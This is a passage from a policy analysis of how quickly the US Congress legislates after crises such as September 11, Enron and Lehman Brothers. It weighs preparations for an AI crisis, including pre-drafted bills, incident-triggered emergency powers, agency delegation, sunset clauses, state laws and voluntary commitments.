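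| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (company accounting) | Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 | Thirty years of reports on auditing |
| Homeland Security Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 25 November 2002 | 440 | A federal commission's proposal for a similar agency |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | SolarWinds hack made public, 13 December 2020 | 15 March 2022 | 457 | A federal commission's recommendations |
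| Oil Pollution Act | Exxon Valdez spill, 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 | 512 | Proposals from the 14-year deadlock |
| Dodd-Frank Act (financial regulation) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 674 | Separate proposals, including one for a consumer finance agency |

The number of days between a shock and the law that responds to it depends on which event starts the count. Donald Trump signed the CARES Act 66 days after officials announced the first American COVID-19 case, and George W. Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley 35 days after WorldCom disclosed its false accounts.

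Most of these laws drew on older ideas. Officials had proposed many of the Patriot Act's provisions before and met substantial criticism, according to *PATRIOT Act*, a history by the privacy group EPIC. The SEC Historical Society says Sarbanes-Oxley reflected three decades of findings by congressional committees and expert panels. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm traces the bank bailout to a proposal the Treasury drafted months before the crash, and the cyber reporting law to recommendations published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

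The three fastest laws in the table gave money or powers mainly to bodies that already existed, and the president's administration wanted all three. This seems to explain their speed better than earlier drafting does, since the slow laws had precursors too. After September 11, Congress widened existing agencies' powers in 45 days but took 440 to create a new department. After Lehman Brothers failed, it approved the bailout in 18 days but took 674 to rewrite financial regulation. An AI safety law in 2026 did not have the White House support that the three fastest laws had.

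#### Comparison with the half-life of rallies

If a rally fades exponentially with a half-life of $h$ days, the share of the gain that remains after $d$ days is

$$\text{share left} = 2^{-d/h}$$

The table uses three half-lives from earlier rallies: 18 days for New Zealand's opposition voters in 2020, 11 weeks for the Gulf War, and about ten months for September 11.

| Days to signature | Half-life of 18 days | Half-life of 77 days | Half-life of 300 days |
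|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 58% | 88% | 97% |
| 45 | 18% | 67% | 90% |
| 240 | under 1% | 12% | 57% |
| 440 | under 1% | 2% | 36% |
| 674 | under 1% | under 1% | 21% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because rallies fade unevenly and support for a leader differs from agreement on a measure. They suggest a law that takes six weeks to pass can usually benefit from a rally, while one that takes eight months usually can't. The slower laws needed something besides the rally. Sarbanes-Oxley passed after a second scandal, the homeland security bill after an election in which Republicans had used its delay against Democrats, and Dodd-Frank with large Democratic majorities and very few Republican votes.

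In the first weeks after an AI crisis, Congress could plausibly give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to report incidents, or give an existing department a narrow emergency power. It is much less likely to settle licensing, liability and preemption in that time. Even the narrow measures may fail. The table includes only shocks that produced a law, so it doesn't show how often Congress passed nothing.

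### Which preparations would help?

The two most promising options are to negotiate a narrow bill before a crisis and to create powers that take effect when a defined incident occurs. Neither requires agreement to last for months after the crisis. Voluntary commitments are the quickest option but the easiest to abandon.

#### Drafting bills in advance

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend keeping "off-the-shelf" international agreements ready. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons. American officials had drafted the plan years before other countries were ready to adopt it. They think negotiators should settle the main obligations and wording early, and design the rest in modules they can adapt to the crisis. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) makes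 the same argument about legislation.

Gabsherm thinks advocates need both short proposals that congressional staff have already seen and relationships with the staff who will draft the law. But gabsherm points out that the texts behind the bailout, the cyber law and the Patriot Act came from relationships inside government. These cases are therefore weak evidence that outside groups can get their proposals into law. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* advises every AI organization to write detailed plans for the one to three most likely crises and update them twice a year, because nobody will have time to think once a crisis begins.

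A prepared bill may not fit the crisis that arrives. The AI Kill Switch Act was ready within two days of OpenAI's disclosure but might not have covered the breach. Drafting a bill also doesn't settle the dispute over preemption, and sponsors would gain more from resolving that dispute early than from refining the text. Co-sponsors from both parties would make it harder for either party to treat the bill as the other party's.

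#### Powers that an incident triggers

Congress could decide now what officials may do after a specified kind of incident. Bank regulators already use automatic triggers. They score the largest banks and apply closer supervision and higher capital requirements to any bank above a threshold. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define triggers for AI in the same way, subject to democratic accountability. TIME reports that in Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed emergency powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models.

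The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both contain emergency powers. According to Crowell & Moring, orders under the FRONTIER Act could also restrict a company's internal use of a model, so they could cover unreleased systems like the one behind the breach.

The trigger is hard to define. A precise definition may miss an incident nobody imagined, while a vague one could let a president punish companies he dislikes. Officials also have to be willing to use the power, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Such powers would still help a willing government, because it would not have to win a vote during a crisis.

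#### Delegation to an agency

Legislators who agree on a goal can pass a short law and leave the technical rules to an agency. This suits AI because an agency can update its tests as models change. Wilkinson and colleagues think crisis responses work best through existing institutions, and they want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

But an agency's priorities can change with the president. Gabsherm notes that a restructuring has already narrowed the American AI Safety Institute's mission. Public trust in an agency can also depend on who runs it, as Democrats' and Republicans' changing views of the CDC showed. Congress could limit these risks by setting deadlines and minimum requirements itself, though its members would have to agree on more before voting.

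#### Sunset clauses with mandatory review

A sunset clause might win votes for an AI law, but AI companies would be far better organized than the public when the law came up for renewal. A permanent law with a mandatory review would not need renewal, but legislators could ignore the review's findings.

Sponsors could instead have only the part their opponents most fear expire. The Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years. If the safety rules were permanent and only the preemption expired, the companies would have to return to Congress to renew the preemption.

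#### State laws as templates

States have produced far more AI law than Congress. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and almost 150 became law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in September 2026 that states should adopt similar safeguards, which Congress could then make national. He calls this "reverse federalism" and says OpenAI has supported frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois.

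State laws let Congress see how a rule works before adopting it, and they remain in force if Congress does nothing. More may follow, since Democrats took full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. But a state law doesn't settle whether the national version should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules, which is what the preemption dispute is about. State laws also differ in what they cover. The Progressive complains that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within fifteen days but gives no public body the power to act on the reports.

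#### Voluntary commitments

Companies can make promises within days, while people are still paying attention. Lehane wants leading AI companies to develop common standards immediately, with or without the government, starting with model monitoring. He says these should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. But Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, so promises may also weaken the case for a law.

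*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear alone will change companies' behaviour. In a simplified version of its model, winning the race to advanced AI is worth $V$, and a disaster with probability $p$ costs every company $D$, whoever wins. The advantage of racing over letting a rival win is

$$(V - pD) - (0 - pD) = V$$

A frightening incident may raise each company's estimate of $D$, but $D$ cancels out. The paper concludes that a warning matters only if it changes the companies' incentives, for example by making them liable for harm. This result assumes that slowing down doesn't make a disaster less likely. If slowing down does reduce the risk, fear gives companies some reason to keep their promises, though still less than a law with penalties would.

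### The case against acting fast

Critics of hasty legislation often cite the Patriot Act. EPIC recounts that Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress one week to pass the administration's bill unchanged. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, obtained some changes, but Congress passed the act with little debate and no committee report. Opponents see the revival of older surveillance plans as opportunism, but many AI safety advocates now also recommend keeping proposals ready for a crisis, a method that works as well for bad proposals as for good ones.

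Sarbanes-Oxley is more disputed. According to the SEC Historical Society, some critics think the turmoil of 2002 produced a hasty law, while others think the turmoil removed the usual obstacles to a good one. Congress spent months on the law, which makes it a better model for an AI bill than the Patriot Act.

Opponents of new AI rules fear a series of overreactions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that a government that responds to each advance with panic and heavier regulation could stifle AI before anyone understands its benefits. A Lawfare article also warns against overreaction, but it recommends that the government hire technical experts and prepare for misuse now, because an unprepared government may find that a crackdown is its only option.

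Even people who want strong rules disagree about which to demand. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* warns that a frightened public might accept harmful policies, such as limits on releasing AI models but not on training them. A commenter replied that limits on release would reduce investment and so slow training too. The February 2020 checklist also acknowledges that declaring an emergency too early will make the next warning harder to believe.

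Slower bargaining may produce a law that lasts longer. The most durable provisions of federal law are those that Congress deliberated on at length, and support for terrorism insurance grew over successive renewals. But delay is riskier if AI improves faster than Congress can negotiate. *Warning shots* argues that nobody should count on a survivable disaster to create political will, because the first serious disaster could kill everyone. It suggests that smaller incidents and public statements could be enough to create it.

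The political calendar may leave time to act without rushing or delaying indefinitely. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advises preparing for the period just after the midterm elections and passing legislation before the primaries end it. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and the presidential primaries begin in early 2028, which leaves about a year. That is long enough for hearings and a deal on preemption, although Trump could still veto the bill.
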